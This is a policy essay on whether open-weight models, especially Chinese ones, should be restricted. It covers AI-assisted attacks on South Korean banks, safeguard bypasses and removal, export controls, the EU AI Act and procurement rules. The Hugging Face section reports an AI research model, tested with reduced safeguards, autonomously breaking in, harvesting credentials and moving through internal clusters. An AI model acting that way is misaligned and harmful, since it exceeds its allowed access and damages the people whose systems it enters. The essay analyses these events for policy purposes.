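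The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and the hosted American model Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike believed, with moderate confidence, that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It did not link the attacks to any known group or accuse the Chinese state.

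Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When asked what the AI had enabled the attacker to do, he said, "All of it." He explained in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) that the tools found weaknesses in websites and carried out attacks that used to require specialist knowledge. He gave equal weight to the victims' poor security. The attacker got in through side systems for employees and loan brokers, which the banks had apparently not tested as carefully as their central systems.

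### What the Korean case shows about marginal risk

If Meyers is right about the attacker's skill, this case is close to the one in Commey's model where an amateur gets nearly the full benefit of a release. Without AI, the attacker would probably have achieved much less. That is far better evidence for the capability objection than anything available in early 2025, when its supporters had to rely on forecasts and refusal tests.

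The attacker may have been less of a beginner than Meyers suggests. In one session, they asked for a security researcher's CV, giving an age of 26 and a degree from a university in Guangdong. If those details were genuine, the attacker may have had some training. Free programs that automate some of the attacks also existed long before chatbots. So AI's contribution lies somewhere between supplying all of the skill and speeding up a familiar kind of crime.

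It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek's model in particular added. V4.1-Flash belongs to DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper line, and its predecessor, V4 Flash, failed to complete a single full exploit in the simulated break-ins described in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*. Attackers evidently do not need the best model to break into poorly defended systems. That is bad news for banks, but it also suggests that several other free models would have worked, and that V4.1-Flash by itself added little risk. The availability of many capable free models may matter much more than any one of them.

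The published evidence also does not show whether the attack depended on open weights. The Korea Times does not say whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model on a private machine or used the company's online service. If the model ran on a private machine, nobody could have intervened. If the attacker used the service, DeepSeek could have noticed the attacks and closed the account. In that case, releasing the weights made no difference, and the fault lies with how DeepSeek polices its customers.

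It is also uncertain whether a closed or American model would have refused. The attacker's tools included Grok 4.6, although its role is unclear from CrowdStrike's findings as reported. The attacker did some of the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can also run other companies' models, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

An incident from July suggests the opposite. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to scan for weak systems and break into them while Western platforms refused to help. If that account is accurate, closed models' safeguards did block this hacker, and a more permissive model enabled the attacks. As with the Korean case, the account doesn't show that open weights were involved, since the hacker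 could have been using DeepSeek's hosted service.

Better-resourced attackers were using similar tools. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group attacked several high-value targets with ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group would probably have breached its targets by other means if DeepSeek had never published anything. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that professional researchers could already find many of the bugs that advanced models find. For attackers and researchers like these, a free model mostly saves time and money.

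All of this evidence, including the GLM-5.3 tests and the Korean breaches, concerns computer crime. It doesn't show whether an open-weight model has helped anyone towards a biological weapon, the risk Amodei had warned about.

### Do the critics apply the argument to Western models?

If a model's abilities make its release dangerous, the objection should also apply to Meta in California and Mistral in Paris whenever their models are capable enough. Özcan and colleagues apply it to both, criticising Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral for publishing only a scheme for moderating users' inputs, with no further testing of dangerous abilities. By that standard, Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 better than either company handled its models, since it published the model's scores on hacking tests and delayed releasing the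 weights.

Anthropic has been consistent about its own products. It held back Mythos Preview because of the same ability it later criticised in GLM-5.3. OpenAI's position is more complicated because it publishes open weights itself. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His warning does not contradict the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had judged to be below its danger threshold. But both companies have a commercial reason to set the limit for open release just above what they give away and below what they sell.

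Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), thought that Beijing might also find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

The House committees' position is harder to defend. They cite GLM-5.3's hacking ability, its removable safeguards and the Korean breaches as evidence against Chinese models. But their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and they complain that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. An American model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a bank robber, and stripping its safeguards would presumably cost about as much.

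The committees can reconcile the two positions if they want American companies to publish models that are good at ordinary business tasks but poor at hacking. That may be difficult, because the same skills serve both purposes. Z.ai says that as it extended GLM-5.3's training, the model became better at hacking than the company expected. If the American models were also good at hacking, replacing Chinese open weights with them would reduce the country's dependence on Beijing but not the risk of misuse.

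## The case for running open models, Chinese ones included

On 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The next day, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would soon run DeepSeek's model on its own servers. The two statements are consistent, because text typed into a copy of R1 in an Indian data centre does not have to leave the country.

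Supporters of open weights can accept every complaint about DeepSeek's app and still want the model. By running it on their own machines, they can keep their data there, often pay less, test the model themselves and continue using it if the supplier withdraws. For these users, a large part of the appeal is that nobody can take published weights back, which is also what worries critics.

### Keeping the data at home

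Vaishnaw presented hosting DeepSeek on Indian servers as the answer to concerns about privacy and data security, according to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025). India had already hosted Meta's Llama this way, he said in News Arena's *Indian servers to host DeepSeek AI to ensure data privacy* (2025). Patel (2025) adds in *Hosting DeepSeek in India will address data privacy concerns, minister says* that security checks would come first and that India was also building a subsidised model of its own.

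The Indian data centre firm Yotta moved faster than the government. On 4 February 2025 it launched myShakti, a public chatbot that runs DeepSeek's model entirely on servers in India. Yotta (2025) said its team had built it in four days. The launch doesn't show that the government carried out its own plan, but it does show how easily a company can turn a published model into a domestic service.

Users of myShakti still have to trust Yotta with their chats, but Yotta is in India, where courts and regulators have authority over it. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, could not get a satisfactory answer from DeepSeek. Local hosting doesn't remove political bias or hidden faults from the weights, so the case for it is strongest for people who worry mainly about their data.

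### Cost and inspection

Relevance AI, a Sydney start-up, builds AI agents for companies such as Canva and KPMG. It used to rely mostly on closed American models. *综述丨中国人工智能模型在澳受关注* (Qi and Liang, 2026) reports that it is moving more tasks to open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek. Open-weight models handled about 5–7.5% of its platform's traffic at the start of 2026 and 20–25% by August. An agent processes far more text than a chatbot because it works in many steps, so the price per token matters more.

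Qi and Liang write for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has a strong incentive to report that Australians like Chinese AI. Their percentages also cover all open-weight models, so the figures don't show how much of the work went to Chinese ones.

Britain's AISI provides better evidence on price. It estimated the cost of using 100 million tokens in a simulated break-in, and Commey gives the results as roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for their hosted services. A company that runs the weights itself pays for computers and staff instead, which makes sense only if it uses the model heavily.

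Hardware can be a serious obstacle to running open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one. A small firm that wants a large model will probably rent it from a hosting company, and its data will go there. The firm still gains some bargaining power, because it can switch to another company that hosts the same weights.

Anyone who holds the weights can also test them without the developer's permission, as CAISI and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security did with DeepSeek's. Such tests cannot rule out a backdoor, but a buyer of a closed American model has even fewer ways to look for one.

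### When Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted defenders. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees too. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

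Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it. The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, foreign customers lost access to an American model because of something a Chinese model could also do.

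The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic's older models had kept working throughout. Switching to another American company might not have helped customers who wanted the newest models, since Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

A Melbourne software firm that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model without warning during its suspension of nearly three weeks, while a competitor running an open-weight model on its own servers would have been unaffected. According to Qi and Liang, Chinese models processed 48% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, in the last week of June, up from 20% a year earlier. The suspension may explain a little of that rise,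 though price probably explains more.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued in March that open weights give a government more control than a vendor's service does, because no vendor can withdraw them. The June order made that argument much more concrete.

This independence is incomplete, because a country with the weights still needs chips, and its copy falls behind as newer models appear. Beijing might also stop Chinese developers from publishing new weights abroad. Users could still run the weights they already had, whereas the American order took away a model they were using.

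American open weights offer the same protection, since the US government cannot switch off a copy of gpt-oss-120b in Melbourne either. The argument favours Chinese models over other open models only where they are better or cheaper.

### Does Australia treat American and Chinese suppliers alike?

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice for company boards on 5 August 2026, less than eight weeks after the order to Anthropic. The agency told directors to assess the risk of relying on AI providers, including "foreign ownership, control and influence". iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* treated this as a question of AI sovereignty.

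The advice names no country or company, so as written it applies equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The directorate wrote it with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. The institute's summary, AICD (2026), tells boards to understand the "strategic and sovereign risks" of their vendors. Its examples of frontier AI are all American: GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Australia's official method for judging foreign control does distinguish between the two countries. A buyer following the Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance* first checks whether the vendor's owner comes from a Five Eyes country (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain or the United States). If so, the buyer considers only ordinary cybersecurity. Otherwise, the buyer also considers whether a foreign government could compel the vendor to hand over data, and whether Australia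 has blamed that country for cyberattacks or imposed sanctions on it.

An Australian company would therefore skip the foreign-control questions for OpenAI but answer them for DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The guidance cites China's National Intelligence Law as an example of the danger. The Department of Home Affairs makes the method optional for businesses, but federal bodies must follow it when buying technology that handles official information, according to techpartner.news' *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*.

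The Five Eyes exemption is easier to defend against concerns about spying than against concerns about continuity of supply. Australia shares intelligence with the United States, and American companies can challenge their government in court. But under the guidance, interference with a contracted service is also a foreign-control risk, and the June order interfered with Anthropic's service to customers around the world.

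The guidance also has seven criteria for deciding whether a government's direction to a vendor is lawful and not malicious. They include transparency, independent approval and a means of redress. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the process was not transparent, so the order might fail at least the transparency criterion. A buyer who stopped at the first question would not check the order against these criteria.

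### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence that open weights can help defenders comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke in through a malicious dataset in July, collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to sort through.

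The security team first tried frontier models through their makers' APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the choice of a Chinese model received more attention than the attack.

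Commey recounts that OpenAI investigated the attack and identified one of its own research models as the main cause. The company had been running the model in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. Because the model was for internal use only, neither a ban on Chinese models nor a limit on open weights would have stopped the attack.

The weak safeguards that CAISI had found in GLM-5.2 may have helped. Investigators and attackers need to work with much the same code, so a model that refuses less can be more useful to both.

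This is only one case, and nobody has compared the models on the same logs, so it isn't clear how often hosted services would refuse such work or whether an American open-weight model would have done as well. Hugging Face also distributes open weights, so it benefits when companies use them. But it only advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an attack, and it said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

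Defenders could also get help without anyone publishing weights. Commey suggests that infrastructure operators keep a vetted model on their own systems, or that AI companies give identified investigators an emergency mode with fewer restrictions, where use is logged and reviewed later. Either might have worked for Hugging Face, but a small charity under attack would be less likely to have a private copy of a frontier model or be able to prove its identity quickly.

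### *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Countries that cannot build frontier models have even fewer choices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions with graphics processors, the chips that run AI, in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Many governments must therefore choose between running small models on ordinary servers and sending their data to a foreign company.

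Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people to unofficial copies, foreign cloud companies or providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people were doing, and the restrictions might not prevent much harm.

This argument assumes that demand for the models would survive a restriction and that authorities can see more of their use now than they could afterwards. Gomes offers some evidence that demand would survive. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

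But smuggling shows only that some people evade a restriction, which may still stop many others. The survey covered public AI services, not downloaded weights. The second assumption is weaker, because nobody supervises a self-hosted copy today unless its operator chooses to.

Gomes concedes that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, but points out that closed models have a similar weakness. In one experiment, researchers undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The comparison is only partly fair, since OpenAI can inspect what customers submit and close their accounts.

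Gomes prefers to let weights spread while building controls into the chips that run them and setting up an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips could record large training runs or limit unapproved ones. Such a system would take years to build, and millions of older chips without the controls would remain in use, so the argument is much stronger against a ban with no alternative than for publishing every model now.

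### A model of who gains from release

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* tries to weigh defenders' gains against attackers'. In its starting case, skilled attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, so withholding a model delays defenders longer. If defenders were faster, the result would reverse. In one of Commey's examples, after a year, release adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

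Amateurs would get the model too, so Commey gives each release policy a score for overall welfare:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

At time *t*, *b* is the benefit from using the model and *H* is the expected harm. The discount rate *ρ* makes later years count for less. *I* is a one-off penalty for irreversible losses.

With Commey's starting numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before the public. This scores −1.067, compared with −1.112 for immediate release with safeguards, −1.459 for keeping the model on the developer's service, and −1.955 for release with minimal restrictions. The scores have no natural units, so only the differences between them matter. Commey warns against taking 1.72 years as a recommendation, since the calculation capped the delay at two years.

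Immediate release with safeguards beats keeping the model on the developer's service by about 0.35. Commey's equations and starting numbers imply this breakdown:

| What changes with release | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| More everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition | +0.74 |
| Less harm from skilled attackers, because many more defenders have the model | +0.59 |
| More misuse by amateurs | −0.60 |
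| Nobody can recall the weights | −0.38 |

The second line depends on the assumption that protection improves when many independent people work on it. Without that bonus, the +0.59 falls to about −0.05, and keeping the model on the developer's service becomes the better choice. That is also the better choice if release brings no extra everyday benefits, or if amateur misuse does over 58% more harm than Commey assumes.

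Nobody knows the true values of the thirteen inputs, so Commey tried 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, the developer's service in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, release with safeguards led the developer's service by only 33.4% to 32.3%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not the probability that each policy is right.

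### Cheap for attackers too

One objection is that a low price helps attackers as well as defenders. AISI's $1.19 was the estimated cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro to attack a simulated network, and a real attacker would pay the same price for the model. Commey acknowledges that producing possible attacks is often cheaper than checking every repair. An attacker needs to find only one of a bank's weak websites, while the bank has to find them all and fix them without breaking anything.

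Australian officials also doubt that most defenders need the best models. In May 2026 the government told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI "to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate's August advice to boards puts repairing known flaws first and lists AI for defence as a medium-term priority. If the officials are right, wider access may help an unskilled attacker more than it helps a typical company, whose biggest problem is outdated software.

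That advice is about preventing break-ins, but Hugging Face needed a capable model after one had already happened. Updating its software would not have shown which credentials the intruder had taken.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. The two most relevant to this dispute are the harm done by attackers who could not act without publicly released models and the extra protection defenders put in place because they have those models. Counting the flaws found is not enough to measure that protection, since a flaw stays dangerous until someone installs the fix.

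Researchers could measure part of the defensive benefit by giving the same attack logs to security teams using hosted models and teams using self-hosted ones, then recording refusals, delays and mistakes. If hosted services rarely refused, or approved exceptions within minutes, the Hugging Face case would be much weaker evidence for running open models.

Investigators would need to establish how skilled attackers were, which other models they could have used, and whether the models they did use ran on private machines. The published evidence on the South Korean bank breaches does not show where the models ran.

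## Who can restrict weights once they are published

One explanation for the 2025 bans is that governments restricted what they could control. A minister can have an app removed from every ministry phone within weeks, but can't recall published weights.

That explains why officials used device bans, but not what they chose to ban. Concern about data explains those choices better. Most of them banned DeepSeek and left ChatGPT alone, though they could have banned both. The Czech government, Victoria and South Australia let agencies run R1 locally, though they could easily have forbidden it on their own servers.

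Governments have some power over weights, but how much depends on how far the model has spread. The developer decides whether to publish it. A site such as Hugging Face stores the file, cloud companies run copies for customers who lack the hardware, and businesses build products on it. End users, including criminals, can skip most of these steps by downloading the file themselves.

### Before publication

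A government can keep a model from everyone only if it has authority over the developer and acts before the developer publishes the weights. The Chinese government has that authority over Z.ai, and the US government has at least some over OpenAI.

The US government has mostly declined to use export controls on open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, the rule did not cover open-weight models. American export rules generally leave out technology that anyone can freely obtain. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, even though this would also have made them available to the foreign governments that worried US officials.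 The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Ten months later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treating access to a model on the company's servers as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

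If the department has that authority, Mayer Brown expects the precedent to affect far more than one or two developers. But the order worked because Anthropic could switch the models off, which no developer can do with published weights.

A licence requirement for open models would have to apply before release. Just Security's *Blanket Bans Software Exports Not Solution AI Arms Race* argues that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse at home, because someone in Ohio who uses an American model to steal from an Ohio bank has exported nothing.

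### Blacklists and chips

The Entity List is a US blacklist of foreign companies, and suppliers need a licence to send American goods and technology to any company on it. It restricts what a Chinese developer can buy, but it doesn't prevent the developer from giving its own work away.

The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. More than a year and a half later, the company published GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) mentions the listing and warns that GLM-5.3's weights are public. The listing may have made it harder for Z.ai to get chips, but it did not stop anyone from downloading the model.

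In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the same blacklist, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Washington had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the distillation accusations.

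Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because developers need them to train models and users need them to run the largest ones. A gang that can't buy or rent enough chips would struggle to run a model as large as Kimi K3.

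Export controls on chips have gaps, though. Smugglers evade them, and attackers can use smaller models, as the one who broke into the South Korean banks did. The controls also sort buyers mainly by country and company, while a criminal can live anywhere. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that such controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Their most plausible benefit is delay. If they held up the next Chinese model by even a few months, banks would have that much longer to repair their websites.

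### Hosting sites

Governments of the countries where Hugging Face does business can press it to delete a model, but determined users could still download the file from Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

European regulators could send Hugging Face the same kind of notice that Berlin's data protection commissioner sent to Apple and Google, but they would need to show that the weights themselves were illegal. The commissioner could cite privacy law, whereas a regulator worried about hacking would need a law that forbids publishing a capable model.

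*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration was weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models.

Such an order could remove the most convenient copies of GLM-5.3 from American sites. It would not remove an equally capable American model, and Z.ai could still offer its own file from Beijing. To stop Americans from getting that file, Washington would have to ban the download itself, and Sharma doubts that this would be lawful. Part of the difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include speech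 protections anyway.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry campaign that banning open models, foreign or domestic, is a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, likewise proposes the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for any others. The US government could make American companies wait for test results before they offer a model, but it would have much less power over a developer in Beijing that published an untested one.

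### Cloud companies

A cloud company knows more about a possible misuser than a download site does, because it has the customer's account and payment details. It can also cut off the customer's access to its machines. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse, and that governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

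In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain powerful models. The proposal never took effect. Its reporting duty would have applied to training, so a customer who rented machines only to run GLM-5.3 could have gone unreported.

A broader rule could require cloud companies to investigate signs of attacks whichever model the customer uses. This would treat American and Chinese weights alike and reach criminals who need rented hardware. But an attacker can evade it by using a stolen account, a cloud company in another country, or a model small enough to run on a private machine. Companies would also have to watch for abuse without reading the confidential data of honest customers, who run open weights partly to keep that data private.

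Developers can also influence cloud companies. Sharma notes that the licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some control over companies that obey contracts, but none over anyone who ignores the licence.

### Businesses and government purchasing

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese model developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

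Financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called "on the table", are an awkward tool because they work best by blocking payments and contracts, and people can download published weights without either. Officials also can't use spending figures to find out who depends on Chinese models. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of them, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

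The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with the Huawei network equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. It thinks models may be harder to trace than radio equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Better records would help a company replace a faulty model or respond to a newly discovered backdoor, but attackers would not keep such records.

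Washington has much clearer authority over what it buys. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, such as the December 2025 defence bill that gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models. The Homeland Security order of July 2026 also works this way, and its clause on third-party products can change what suppliers use. Purchasing rules protect government systems, and perhaps some of the suppliers' other customers, but they don't restrict criminals' use of the models.

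### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating developers before release. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

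The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The reasoning is that open release already provides much of the information that the documentation would contain, but doesn't make a dangerous model safe. The developer of such a model must do all of the following, whether or not it publishes the weights:

- notify the European Commission that the model meets the test for systemic risk;
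- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations in training. R1 probably falls below that. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each one. A standard estimate allows six operations per active weight per token:

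6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold, and R1's later training added comparatively little. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, but the example shows that an efficient developer can make a very capable model without triggering the presumption.

Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can't easily monitor the use of published weights. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order for an open model could stop only its official distribution in Europe.

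Someone who only removes a model's safeguards would usually escape the developer's duties as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power, which is far below that threshold.

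The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It isn't clear whether the Commission has used these powers against a Chinese developer. If it does, it may face the same difficulty as Europe's privacy regulators, who waited months for DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU. Those regulators could try to block DeepSeek's service there, but a developer that only publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe has less to lose.

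### Beijing's choice

The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more power than any other over whether the next ones are released. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The talks reportedly covered both closed and more open models. Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future releases. By October, Beijing had proposed export restrictions, ABC News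 reported.

Chinese legal experts had discussed a more detailed scheme in May. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them within China. The scheme isn't official policy, but The Straits Times presents it as a hint of what Beijing might do.

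Beijing can let Chinese companies use a model through a monitored service while refusing access to foreigners, but it can't expect weights published to everyone in China to stay there. To limit overseas access effectively, it would have to keep the weights private. That would also keep them from foreign criminals, even if Beijing's motive was to protect a national asset.

On 17 July, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as a promise to keep publishing weights. In the same speech, Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

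Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. The commerce ministry was similarly two-sided in October when it responded to the American ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies, saying China placed "equal emphasis on development and security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Open release has won Chinese developers attention, investment and talent, and it lets them reach foreign users without providing all the chips to serve them. Sharma adds that adopters come to depend more on the supplier's next model than on the weights they already have. If so, Beijing gains influence from continued releases and can use that influence by threatening to stop them.

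Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open release, because the state already watches Chinese internet users closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to end it. He infers that officials did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped them. That is plausible, although officials may have lacked a process for judging models quickly. GLM-5.3 was a harder case, and its weights still came out after Z.ai's announcement had given officials at least two weeks' warning of what the model could do.

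### Which measures reduce misuse

The table separates misuse by outsiders, such as bank thieves, from the safety of a government's own systems.

| Measure | Who can impose it | Effect on misuse by outsiders | Effect on government systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or delay publication | The developer's own government | Potentially large, if attackers have no equal substitute | Fewer attackers may have the model |
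| Tests and safeguards before release | The developer's government; the EU for models offered there | Useful if bad results delay or prevent release; otherwise small | Buyers learn about faults |
| Removal from hosting sites | Governments with authority over the site | Small: deters casual users | Very little |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Governments with authority over the cloud company | Moderate for attackers who rent hardware | Indirect |
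| Entity List | United States | None for published weights; may delay later models | Very little |
| Purchasing rules and device bans | Any government | Almost none | Direct protection from the banned product's own risks |
| Security standards for banks and hospitals | Any government, within its borders | Doesn't prevent attempts, but makes fewer succeed | Direct, if agencies meet the same standards |

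Measures taken before publication could reduce misuse the most, but they also burden honest users the most. A hospital that wants a private model, for example, loses access along with criminals. Cloud checks interfere less with ordinary use, so they are worth trying even though they would miss skilled attackers and people with their own machines.

### What a country without a frontier developer can do

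Such a country can ban models from its own agencies' devices and require banks to fix security flaws in their websites. It can make local cloud companies check their customers and cooperate with the police. It can also test new models as soon as they appear, so that companies know what capabilities attackers have just gained. None of these measures needs permission from Washington or Beijing, and all except the device bans also work against attackers who use American models.

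A small country can do very little alone to restrict the publication of weights. South Korea got DeepSeek to change its service by making the changes a condition of the app's return, but a company doesn't need an app store to publish weights. A small country can join others, preferably including a market as large as the EU's, in demanding tests before release.

A smaller country may depend on larger powers even in its choices about its own AI. Sharma recounts that Malaysia launched a "sovereign" AI system in 2025, with DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips, and retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure.

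Washington and Beijing also have a dialogue on AI, which the Chinese commerce ministry mentioned in its October statement. A smaller country isn't part of that dialogue, but after an attack like the one on South Korea's banks, it would have a concrete case to put to both governments.

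## Did concern about China crowd out concern about misuse?

Most of the governments that restricted DeepSeek in 2025 did not cite the risk that criminals might use its weights. One possible explanation is that attention to the model's Chinese origin crowded out attention to the misuse of open weights, or action on it. The absence of misuse from an order about ministry phones isn't enough to establish that cause. The better test is to compare what governments did about misuse before and after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

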